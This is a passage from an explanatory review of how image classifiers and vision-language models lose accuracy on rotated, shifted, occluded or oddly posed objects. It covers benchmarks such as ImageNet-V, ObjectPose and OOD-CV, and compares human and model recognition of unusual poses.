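Dong and colleagues tested 100 rigid objects, all of them 3D models, so that they could compare each reconstruction with the original. The table shows the share of images that a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) got wrong:

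| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used for the reconstruction | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random views within the allowed limits | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Views from the learned distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Its centre, rendered from the reconstruction | 98% | 92% |
| Its centre, rendered from the original model | 91% | 88% |

The last two rows show that most of the failures did not depend on flaws in the reconstruction. The entropy term helped the failures carry over to the original models. Without it, ResNet-50 failed on slightly more views from the distribution (92.0%) but on fewer of the original models (87%). The search could also cause errors without showing a new side of the object. When restricted to in-plane rotation, shifts and zoom, it still produced errors on 76.9% of ResNet-50's images.

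The team also filmed eight real objects from viewpoints close to those the search had found. Seven of them fooled ResNet-50 in at least 81% of the frames, including a model school bus that it often classified as a harmonica. The eighth object, an orange, never fooled it.

### ImageNet-V and its successor

Running a new search for every model takes a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues published ImageNet-V, a fixed set of views found by search. It has 100 images of each of the 100 objects, drawn from the regions that had fooled ResNet-50. Of the 40 classifiers they tested, most got 70 to 80% of ordinary views right, but the best on ImageNet-V, a large vision transformer, scored 49.85%.

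These scores come from views the team selected for being difficult, so they don't measure accuracy on unusual views in general. As with ImageNet-A, the selection also puts one model, here ResNet-50, at a disadvantage. The set contains no animals or other objects that change shape.

A search that learns a single region can also miss failures elsewhere. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) mapped a classifier's loss over camera angles and found several separate areas of bad viewpoints around one object. Their search therefore learns several regions at once. With five regions, it fooled ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did and covered a much wider range of views. They used it to build ImageNet-V+, which has about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects. Models with standard training scored at most 29.37% on it.

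### Are the images physically possible?

Rotating and shifting a rigid 3D model preserves the shape of its parts and gives the correct perspective, but may put the object in a position it could never end up in. The objects in Alcorn and colleagues' renders float in front of a grey background, so the search accepts both a bus lying on its roof and a bus balanced on one headlamp. Ruling out the second would take a physics simulation or a person to check the results.

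Newer work often replaces the radiance field with *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many soft ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. It also starts from photographs, and it renders quickly. *AdvScene* (2026) uses it to test adversarial patches from controlled camera positions. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) insert extra objects into reconstructed street scenes to make training images. They argue that using explicit 3D transformations makes the placements physically plausible, which is the same guarantee described earlier.

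Splats can still show things that no real surface would. The input photographs give a reconstruction little information about views far from them. *SplatFormer* (2024) tests this case, with input cameras at most 10 or 20 degrees above the horizontal and test views at 70 to 90 degrees. The colour of each ellipsoid can also change with the viewing direction. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this to hide textures on a car that appear only from certain angles and fool a detector. A search for bad views could find a similar flaw that no attacker planted, and the failure would then come from the reconstruction rather than the car.

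Generative models need even less input, but their images are less certain to be realistic. Ruan, Liu and colleagues' AdvDreamer (*AdvDreamer Unveils*, 2024) works from a single photograph. It cuts out the object, fills in the background, estimates the object's full 3D shape, turns it, and blends it back into the scene. A second network, trained on 120,000 images rated for realism and physical plausibility, steers the search away from distorted results. This network raised the average plausibility rating from 1.39 to a still middling 2.57 on a five-point scale. It makes impossible images less likely but can't exclude them.

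One of the vision-language models tested, a version of OpenCLIP, got 98.0% of the original photographs right, 62.6% of randomly transformed ones, 54.0% of those from the searched region and 18.0% of those at its centre. The originals had not gone through the same editing, so some of the fall from 98.0% to 62.6% may come from the editing.

The team also recreated the poses found by the search with 12 real objects and filmed them. OpenCLIP had got every ordinary photograph of these objects right and every generated image wrong. It was right 51.3% of the time on the new footage, so the real poses reduced its accuracy about half as much as the generated images did. A real photograph of the object in the pose remains the best proof that the view is possible.

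Some generative searches don't change the pose. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) keep a vehicle's pixels and generate new surroundings that might make a detector miss it. About 6.6% of their images caused a failure, and some contained unnatural objects or odd road markings. The researchers checked realism with measures of image similarity, which don't test whether a scene could exist.

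### Average failure and worst case

Suppose that a model fails on 5% of the views of a bus. The chance that 100 independent random views include at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$$

or 99.4%. Finding a view that fools this model is therefore almost certain, even without a clever search. If only one view in 1,000 failed, 3,000 random views would still turn up a failure 95% of the time.

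The *average failure rate* is the share of views on which a model fails, with views weighted by a chosen distribution. A *worst-case* measure is based on whether the model fails on any allowed view, and researchers often report it as the share of objects for which a search found such a view. If a model fails on 5% of the views of every object, its average failure rate is 5% and its worst-case rate is 100%.

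The two measures can give quite different pictures of the same models. In their 2023 study, Ruan and colleagues compared the errors of four classifiers on random views with their errors in the regions that ViewFool found for each of them. The second column is not a pure worst case, because it averages over a bad region, but it shows the contrast:

| Model | Type | Errors on random views | Errors in the searched region |
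|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 79.2% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 64.1% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 32.3% | 80.4% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 19.9% | 73.9% |

On random views, Swin-B made less than a third as many errors as ResNet-50. In the searched regions it made about four-fifths as many.

A model's average performance depends on which views are included and how they are weighted, while the worst case found depends on the range of views searched and how thorough the search is. When Dong and colleagues varied only the camera's rotation, widening the allowed angles raised ResNet-50's error rate in the searched region from 68.6% to 84.3%. If a search finds no view that fools a model, such views may still exist, since a longer or better search might find one.

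The average is better for predicting how many errors a fleet of vehicles will make and for comparing models on the same views. A worst-case search is more useful if someone could choose the view on purpose, or if a single error could kill. It can also supply examples that help show why a model fails. However, the views it finds are not necessarily the best training data. Zanjani and colleagues found that placing objects where the detector's loss was highest did not make their extra training images more efficient.

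For accidents, the size of the failing region also matters. ViewFool's regions had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees in yaw, wide enough for a camera to enter one by chance. Successive frames of a video show almost the same view, so the assumption of independence behind the 99.4% does not hold on the road. A car might identify an overturned bus in all 100 frames or in none, depending on which side it approaches from.

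## Which transformations lower accuracy most?

In tests that render an object and change one thing at a time, turning the object usually lowers accuracy more than moving it, shrinking it or changing the colour of the light. In a test on photographs, covering half of the object lowered accuracy far more than turning it. The sizes of these effects vary between studies even more than their order does. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 7.8 points on unfamiliar poses in one study and by 50.6 in another, because the studies used different objects, labels and training. It therefore makes sense to rank changes only within a study.

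The ranking of transformations depends on how strongly the researchers applied each one. Rotation and lighting changes have no common unit, so a study that pairs severe rotation with a mild change in lighting will find that rotation lowers accuracy more.

### ObjectPose: 17 objects and 38 networks

In 2022, Abbas and Deny built ObjectPose, a set of rendered images, to measure how rotation affected the classifiers of the time. They placed 3D models of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench, in their usual positions and rotated each about one axis in steps of 2 degrees. They made three such series per object, each on three backgrounds, for a total of 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of the usual position served as the upright control.

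The team began with about 30 object models and kept only those that a ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time when upright. They also left out rotations that look ordinary, such as rotating a truck about its vertical axis. The results therefore apply to objects that are easy to recognise when upright, in poses the team chose because they look unusual.

All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses. Their accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points, with a mean of 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a 480-million-parameter convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Networks trained only on ImageNet's standard training set clustered near the bottom.

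But more data did not always help. A smaller network of 66 million parameters, given the same training as the winner, did about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images. The SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat the winner. CLIP did worse than expected for a model trained on 400 million images, and improved only slightly when its captions mentioned that the object was upside down or rotated.

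The best network made its errors mainly on certain objects. It did very well on the forklift in every orientation, but it classified a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine.

Accuracy was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees, even though an object is farthest from its usual position at 180. This may be because a 180-degree turn about an axis perpendicular to the line of sight only mirrors the object's outline, while a 90-degree turn can show a narrow end instead of a long side.

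Abbas and Deny also rotated the objects in the image plane to test whether newly visible surfaces caused the drop in accuracy. Most networks did only slightly better on these images than on the out-of-plane ones. The gap was larger for the strongest networks, which did better on in-plane rotations across the full range of angles. The comparison may understate the difference, because the out-of-plane rotations were around the object's own axes. If such an axis points partly towards the camera, the rotation is partly in-plane.

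### When the background turns as well

Turning the whole image keeps the object aligned with its background but makes both unfamiliar. The strongest networks in the ObjectPose study, including Noisy Student and SWAG, did better when the background turned with the object, while most of the weaker ones did better when the background stayed upright.

Abbas and Deny think the weaker networks rely on familiar features of an upright background, while the stronger ones lose accuracy because the object and background don't match. Two further tests support this interpretation. Replacing the background with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most networks on unusual poses but raised that of the strongest. When only the background turned and the object stayed upright, the weaker networks lost accuracy and the strongest did not.

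Noisy Student's training included rotated images, which could explain why it handles them so well. SWAG's training images were only cropped and flipped, so training on rotated images can't explain its result.

### Rotation compared with size, position and light

For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered more than 7 million images of objects from 54 categories. They gave each factor a standard value, then varied one factor at a time. They tested 11 models, both after training only a new last layer on the 54 categories and after retraining the whole network. In both cases, the training images showed objects only in the standard setting, and the test images showed different objects.

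With the whole network retrained, the models got 82.7% of the new objects right in the standard setting. Changing the orientation lowered this by an average of 50.0 points, compared with 22.1 for the background, 20.2 for size, 6.4 for position and 3.2 for the colour of the light. Orientation caused the largest drop for every model under both training methods.

These drops probably don't come mainly from retraining on images without any variation in pose, because CLIP had comparable drops without further training. The small effect of light is less informative, because the team varied only its hue. Deep shadow or glare might have had a larger effect.

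*PUG* (2023), Meta's collection of rendered image sets, varies the three directions of rotation separately. Its ImageNet set has 724 objects from 151 categories and again varies one factor at a time. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy was 44% when the object turned about its vertical axis (yaw), but 26% for pitch and 24% for roll. It was 41% when the size changed and 29% when the background changed.

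The set has no upright control, so these figures rank the transformations but don't show how much each one lowers accuracy. Yaw also had an advantage, because one of its six angles was the ordinary 0 degrees, while pitch and roll started at 45. This isn't enough to explain the gap. Even if the models had got every image at 0 degrees right, they would have averaged 33% on the other five yaw angles. Turning an object that stays on its base therefore seems to lower accuracy less than tipping it over, as Alcorn and colleagues also found when they changed one angle at a time.

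Accuracy under changed lighting was 8% in the same set. The lighting tests used strong colours, such as pure red and blue, in a setting called "Opera". The orientation and size tests used a plain salt flat, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the failure was due to the light.

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of the images a model got right in a reference view it still got right after the change. Unlike in the accuracy drop, new correct answers can't offset new errors in this measure. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

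The scenes showed household objects in a kitchen, and the reference view was from 45 degrees above the horizontal. Moving the camera straight overhead or down to the level of the object greatly reduced accuracy for all ten networks. The best network kept about 73% of its correct answers in the overhead view.

The type of change also affected which network did better, so a single robustness score would hide differences between them. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was generally more robust to rotation and small object size than Swin, a transformer of similar size. Swin was slightly better when another object covered part of the target, particularly when most of the target was hidden.

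### In photographs, occlusion does the most damage

The original *OOD-CV* (2021) benchmark sorted real photographs by what was unusual about them: the object's shape, pose or texture, the surroundings, or the weather. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged it and added occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants over 40 to 60% of each object. The set has ten categories, such as buses, chairs and sofas. The team found many of the photographs through searches such as "car+hotdog" and discarded those with more than one unusual feature.

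A ResNet-50 classified 83.9% of the ordinary test images correctly. Occlusion lowered its accuracy by 25.4 points and unusual surroundings by 18.8. Unfamiliar poses lowered it by 7.8 points, the least of the six transformations. The average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 40.6 to 10.0 with occlusion, 27.0 with unusual surroundings and 30.4 with unfamiliar poses. Changes in texture and shape reduced its precision less than unfamiliar poses did.

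This order is almost the reverse of that in the rendered tests, but "pose" means something milder here. The test poses did not overlap with those in Zhao and colleagues' own training images, but they could still look ordinary to a person. The classifiers had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have included some of these views. Choosing among ten labels is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

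Among the other categories, shape comes closest to deformation, but it compares chairs of different designs, not one chair before and after folding. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that each category isolates a single factor. A ResNet-50 trained on the OOD-CV training images did better on generated pictures of bad weather than on OOD-CV's photographs of it, even as the generated weather got worse. The CNS-Bench team concluded that other strong factors also vary in the photographs, but the generated weather may instead have been easier to see through.

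### Why filmed objects cause fewer errors than renders

Abbas and Deny also tested their 38 networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, the set of videos that people filmed while walking around objects. On the ten categories they chose, accuracy averaged only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The drop on ObjectPose was almost six times as large. Four networks did about equally well on CO3D and ImageNetV2.

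Most of the networks got over 80% of the upright renders right, so artificial graphics are probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Poor detail on the underside of a 3D model could still account for part of it.

The choice of views, which Abbas and Deny suggest, is a more likely explanation. Walking around an upright toaster is much like turning it about its vertical axis, the rotation that caused the fewest errors in *PUG*. ObjectPose left out many of these easier rotations and concentrated on the others.

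The datasets also have only two categories in common, bench and bicycle. CO3D's ten categories include broccoli, bananas and hot dogs, which each look similar from many sides, while ObjectPose consists mostly of vehicles and furniture.

The 5.2-point difference does not isolate the effect of view, because the two sets also show different objects in different places. The same networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although both contain mostly ordinary views. CO3D's frames, each with one centred object, may also be easier than ImageNetV2's photographs in every respect except the view, in which case the effect of view would be larger than 5.2 points.

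A better test would film the same toaster standing up and lying on its back. The closest evidence so far is AdvDreamer's real footage, on which OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about half. AdvDreamer chose those poses because they fooled the model, so the footage shows that odd poses can cause large drops in real photographs, but not how large the drop is for a typical odd pose.

### Shifts of one pixel and turns of 30 degrees

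Much smaller changes can also alter a model's answer. Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted or resized images by one pixel and found that the top label changed in up to 30% of cases. The highest rates came from small pictures on a large black canvas, which look unlike most training images. When they shifted an ordinary crop by one pixel, the label changed in 5 to 14% of images across the networks in their table.

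This happens partly because networks skip positions. In one of the networks, the total skipping factor is 60, so an exact guarantee would cover only shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, or one in every 3,600 possible shifts.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the crop test on newer models. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted label in 2.4% of images for DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, and 5.6% for OpenCLIP. A changed label is not necessarily a new error, because the model's first answer may have been wrong.

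The models' internal representations were less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's representation of each image to find the most similar of about 1,300 pictures in the same class. For 38% of the images, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match. This matters for systems that use the representation directly, for example to search for similar pictures.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested larger changes that still look harmless, rotating images in-plane by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their width or height. A ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73.2% with random shifts, 67.9% with random rotations and 63.4% with both.

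When the team tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, and counted the image as wrong if the network misclassified any of them, accuracy fell to 31.4%. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did by this measure too. Lost content at the edges can't be the main reason for the drop, because accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% under random rotations and shifts for a network trained on images with a wide black border, which kept everything in the frame.

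### Several changes at once

Several changes can occur together, as when an overturned bus is also far away. Abbas and Deny first turned objects about all three axes at once, on a grey background. Accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than with a turn about one axis. They then also shrank the objects to about the smallest size at which the two researchers could still recognise them. Accuracy was now 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than on the upright control, and the best network got 75% of the images right.

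A simple rule predicted most networks' accuracy well: multiply the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on shrunken ones. If a model is right on 85% of the rotated objects and 90% of the shrunken ones, the rule predicts

$$0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.765$$

or 76.5% for objects that are both rotated and small.

The rule assumes that the two causes of failure are independent, so that shrinking removes the same share of correct answers whether or not the object has turned. If every object that fails when small also failed when rotated, and the changes did not otherwise affect each other, accuracy would stay at 85%. If no object failed in both cases, accuracy would fall to 75%. The independent case is in between. Under this rule, if five changes each left 90% accuracy on their own, a model would be right only 59% of the time when all five were combined.

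The rule also has a flaw, because it counts ordinary errors twice. Suppose the model gets 95% of the objects right when they are upright and at full size. Some of the failures on rotated objects are then objects that it would have missed anyway, and the same is true of the shrunken ones. Dividing the product by the upright accuracy corrects for this:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.90}{0.95} = 0.805$$

The correction is small when upright accuracy is high, as it was for most networks on ObjectPose. It matters more for the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues tested. Multiplying its accuracies under random shifts and random rotations gives 49.7%, while the corrected formula gives 65.5%, much closer to the 63.4% they measured.

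In the photographs of Zhao and colleagues, combined changes lowered accuracy more than either formula predicts. Their ResNet-50 got 76.1% right with unfamiliar poses and 65.1% with unusual surroundings. The simple product of these accuracies is 49.5% and the corrected product is 59.0%, but accuracy with both changes was 43.5%. Accuracy was also 3 to 4 points below the simple product when pose was combined with texture, weather or occlusion. The detector's average precision fell to 7.6 when both pose and surroundings changed, from 30.4 and 27.0 when only one did.

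One explanation is that models rely more on the surroundings when the object is hard to recognise, so losing both cues lowers accuracy more than the separate losses suggest. But the photographs with two changes show different objects from those with one, and may be harder for other reasons. Abbas and Deny's test is less open to this problem because they could apply both changes to the same 3D model.

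### The task changes the order

Newer comparisons often test systems that do more than name objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. They were most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, and less vulnerable to changes in light, background or the arrangement of objects. Models with an extra camera on the robot's wrist coped better with changes in viewpoint.

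*LCLA* (2026) reports how often a robot found its way through an unfamiliar room. With one image encoder, it succeeded in 77.1% of attempts. Lowering the camera by 20 centimetres reduced this to 65.4%, about as much as very dim light did (64.6%). With another encoder, very dim light reduced success somewhat more than lowering the camera did, and moderately low light did not reduce it.

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) reports a different pattern for models that estimate distances from a single image, which were fairly robust to changes in lighting and object pose but less robust to occlusion and changes of material. The robustness to pose is plausible because a model can estimate how far away an overturned bus is without identifying it as a bus.

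The most harmful transformation can even differ between tasks for the same model. In *RoboStressBench* (2026), occlusion and clutter lowered accuracy most when vision-language models had to locate objects, but several models lost more accuracy to unusual materials or viewpoints when they had to plan an action. Anyone building such a system would have to measure the effect of each transformation on the task the system will perform.

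### The main results by study

The table lists drops in percentage points unless otherwise noted. It has no row for one object changing its shape, because the "shape" test compares different objects.

| Transformation | Size of effect | Models tested | Study | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one axis, renders | 29.5 on average (14.5 to 45.5) | 38 classifiers | Abbas and Deny | 2022 |
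| Rotation about three axes and smaller size, renders | 24.5 to 78.2 | 38 classifiers | Abbas and Deny | 2022 |
| Filmed views from all around | 5.2 below ImageNetV2 | 38 classifiers | Abbas and Deny | 2022 |
| Orientation, renders | 50.0 | 11 retrained models | Ibrahim and colleagues | 2022 |
| Background | 22.1 | Same | Same | 2022 |
| Size | 20.2 | Same | Same | 2022 |
| Position | 6.4 | Same | Same | 2022 |
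| Colour of light | 3.2 | Same | Same | 2022 |
| Occlusion, photographs | 25.4 | ResNet-50 | Zhao and colleagues | 2023 |
| Surroundings | 18.8 | Same | Same | 2023 |
| Texture | 16.3 | Same | Same | 2023 |
| Shape | 15.2 | Same | Same | 2023 |
| Weather | 12.4 | Same | Same | 2023 |
| Pose | 7.8 | Same | Same | 2023 |
| Random in-plane rotation up to 30 degrees | 8.1 | ResNet-50 | Engstrom and colleagues | 2017 |
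| Random shift up to 10% | 2.7 | Same | Same | 2017 |
| Worst combination of the two | 44.5 | Same | Same | 2017 |
| Random one-pixel shift | Label changes in 2.4% and 5.6% of images | DINOv2 and OpenCLIP | Shifman and Weiss | 2024 |
| Camera 20 cm lower | 6.1 and 11.7 fewer successes per 100 attempts | Robot navigation with two encoders | *LCLA* | 2026 |
| Very dim light | 8.7 and 12.5 fewer successes per 100 attempts | Same | Same | 2026 |

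## Do people recognise objects in unusual poses better than models?

People recognised rotated objects far better than most 2024 models when they had time to look. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they scored about the same as vision-only networks. One model has matched people on a newer kind of test, where the task is to judge whether two views show the same object.

The studies of rendered objects in the previous section had no human scores for the same images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same images and the same two answers to choose from.

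### 51 objects and two answers

The team used 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet categories, such as a forklift and a corkscrew. Each object had a clear upright position and looked different when turned. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the network with the smallest drop on ObjectPose, also had to label each object correctly when it was upright.

They rendered each object in 180 random orientations without a background, then picked one view that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the final set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and labelled correctly, and 45 rotated and labelled incorrectly.

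Each image came with the correct label and a wrong one. The wrong label was EfficientNet's prediction if that was incorrect, and otherwise usually its second-best prediction. For example, for one view of a stretcher, the choice was between "stretcher" and "matchstick".

The 24 human observers were students in Finland. Each saw 49 objects, with each object in a single pose. Half the observers saw each image for 40 ms and half for 150 ms. A flickering pattern of coloured squares, called a mask, then replaced the image for half a second to interrupt further processing. The two labels appeared after the mask, and observers had unlimited time to choose. Later they saw the same images again with the labels alongside and no time limit, and took about two seconds per answer.

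The team tested five pure vision networks, chosen for their good results on ObjectPose, and left out EfficientNet. For each image, they counted the label that the network scored higher of the two as its answer. They also tested seven vision-language models, giving each the image and the two labels.

| Observer | Upright | Turned | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | −0.9 |
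| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 9.6 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 20.4 |
| Five pure vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 32.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2 |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 31.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | 46.4 |

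With unlimited viewing time, turning the objects did not lower people's accuracy. The best pure vision network, SWAG, got only 70.1% of the turned objects right. When people saw each image for just 40 ms, they did no better than SWAG on the turned objects. Turning the objects lowered their accuracy less than it lowered the networks', but this was because the short viewing time had already lowered their accuracy on upright objects.

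Vision-language models varied much more in accuracy than pure vision networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate as people with unlimited time. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, but with 96 turned images, pure guessing could produce that score, and the team counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. Rewording the prompt changed scores slightly on the images that had fooled EfficientNet, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

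Ollikka and colleagues could not tell why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have included more images of rotated objects, or even pictures of the same 3D models, which were available online. Newer models have since replaced all the Gemini, GPT and Claude versions in the table, so their scores reflect the state of the art in 2024.

### Did the design favour people?

Choosing images based on EfficientNet's errors put other networks at a disadvantage, because networks tend to share weaknesses. The five pure vision networks correctly labelled 80.0% of the turned images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% of those it got wrong. People did about equally well on both groups.

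But selection doesn't explain the whole gap. On the images that EfficientNet had got right, people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%, compared with 82% for SWAG. The selection does mean that the networks' overall score underestimates their accuracy on random poses. EfficientNet had misclassified almost half of the turned images in the test, whereas it failed on about 14.5% of poses in ObjectPose. Weighting the two groups to match the ObjectPose failure rate would raise the networks' average from 67.1% to about 76%.

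The missing background is less of a concern for the comparison, because the networks got almost all of the upright images right and those had no background either. They also got 91% to 100% right when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial graphics were not the problem. The results might still differ in real scenes, where the surroundings can help or mislead both people and models.

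With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50%, so the scores make recognition look better than it was. Suppose that an observer recognises a share k of the objects and guesses on the rest. The observer's accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/2, which gives

$$k = 2a - 1$$

By this formula, the networks recognised 34% of the turned objects. People recognised 40% at 40 ms, 77% at 150 ms and 98% without a time limit. These are rough figures, because the wrong labels were not random. A network with the same weaknesses as EfficientNet would often choose the wrong label, and could score below 50% without guessing.

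Choosing between two options is also easier than naming an object from scratch. Someone who doesn't recognise the stretcher may still see that it can't be a matchstick. The 98.9% therefore doesn't mean that people could have named almost every object unaided.

### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

At 40 ms, people and pure vision networks had similar accuracy on turned objects, but two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. *Error consistency* measures how far their errors coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed it for comparing people with networks, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

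$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa compares this with the share actually observed, c_obs:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the observers always succeed and fail together, and 0 means that they do so no more often than chance predicts. Take a person who gets 70% of the images right and a network that gets 67% right. By chance, they would agree on 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.568, or 56.8%, of the images. If they actually agree on 70%, then

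$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.568}{1 - 0.568} = 0.31$$

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed how to interpret kappa when two observers are equally accurate. A kappa of 0.31 would result if one observer copied the other's answers on 31% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

They also point out that kappa can't be high when the accuracies are far apart. Kappa between people with unlimited time (98.9% accurate) and the average network (67.1%) could be at most about 0.04, even if the network got every image wrong that people did. This is why the comparison has to use people who saw the images only briefly.

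Ollikka and colleagues combined the twelve people who viewed images for 40 ms into four groups of three, so that each group saw every turned image once. The networks made similar errors to one another, although they differed in design and training. People's errors were on average not consistent with the networks' errors, and varied more between groups than the networks' errors did between networks.

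People and networks sometimes failed on different images. All five networks chose "matchstick" for the stretcher and "unicycle" for a mountain bike, while three of the four human groups got each right. For one view of a jellyfish, all five networks were correct, but three of the four groups chose "lampshade". The researchers suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details, such as the stretcher's thin legs. However, they picked these examples after seeing the results. Testing the idea would require changing an object's texture and shape separately.

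The measurements are also noisy. Klein and colleagues list this study among those that reported no confidence intervals for error consistency. They found that the 95% interval can span about 0.2 even with 400 images, and they recommend using at least 1,000. With 96 turned images, the kappa of 0.31 in the example above could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.5.

Averaging over many pairs of observers reduces this problem. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than with people, but the test treated all 30 pairs as independent, even though each network appeared in several. People who see an image for 40 ms probably also guess more often, and random guesses make human errors look more varied.

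A separate experiment with far more trials found the same pattern. In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) rotated 176 objects in depth and showed them to 15 people for 200 ms, followed by a mask. Each person completed 1,280 test trials and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People were more accurate than the networks, but both had trouble with the same angles. Accuracy fell when objects turned to the side and fell further when the view was from above or below. Error consistency was high among most networks, moderate among people, and low between people and networks, so people and networks can find the same kinds of view difficult and still fail on different objects.

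### What is the extra viewing time for?

People's accuracy on turned objects rose from 69.8% at 40 ms to 88.4% at 150 ms and 98.9% with no time limit. This suggests that recognising an object in an unusual pose takes extra processing. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several forms that processing could take.

People may simply need to gather more evidence. The signals that reach the brain are noisy, and a longer look averages out some of the noise. Coarse and fine detail also reach the brain's visual areas at different times, so the fine detail that identifies an object may arrive late.

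Feedback within the visual system is another possible explanation. For roughly the first 80 ms, signals travel mainly from the areas that process simple features to those that process more complex ones. The later areas then begin to send signals back, which may help to group features and fill in missing parts. Earlier studies suggest that a mask disrupts this feedback. If so, feedback would have had little chance to help at 40 ms and more at 150 ms, which fits the results.

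Eye movements and exchanges between the visual system and other brain areas probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms, but they could explain some of the remaining improvement. People may also mentally rotate the object towards its upright position, as psychologists have long suggested.

The results don't show which of these explanations is right, because a longer look gives people both more evidence and more time for feedback, and the researchers recorded only answers, not brain activity or eye movements. Unlimited viewing also differed in more than time. There was no mask, people had seen the images before, and the labels were visible alongside the picture. People could therefore check whether "stretcher" or "matchstick" fitted the picture while looking at it, which they couldn't do when the labels appeared only after the image had gone. Showing the labels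 before a brief flash of the image would help to separate the effect of time from that of the labels.

None of the pure vision networks can use extra time in this way, because they process an image in a single pass through a fixed series of layers, however difficult the image is.

### MOCHI: finding the odd one out

All of these tests involve naming or categorising an object. In a different kind of test, a person or model sees two views of one object and one view of another, and picks the odd one out. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a benchmark of more than 2,000 such sets of three images. It includes chairs and other everyday objects as well as abstract shapes with no name. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials.

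People scored 78% and the best model, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For a choice among three images, these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct. The best CLIP model scored 33% on the same scale. DINOv2-Giant has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest DINOv2 tested, but scored only 11 points higher.

People took longer on the trials where DINOv2-Giant did badly. Eye tracking on some of the images showed that people looked at much the same parts of an object as each other, but these parts matched the ones DINOv2 weighted most heavily no better than chance. People may solve the harder trials by looking longer, but a correlation can't prove this. Bonnen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than 100 ms did only about as well as models, much as in the naming test.

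The comparison was not quite equal. People saw all three images together and could look back and forth between them. The models processed each image separately, and a small classifier then compared the results.

### Training on several views of each object

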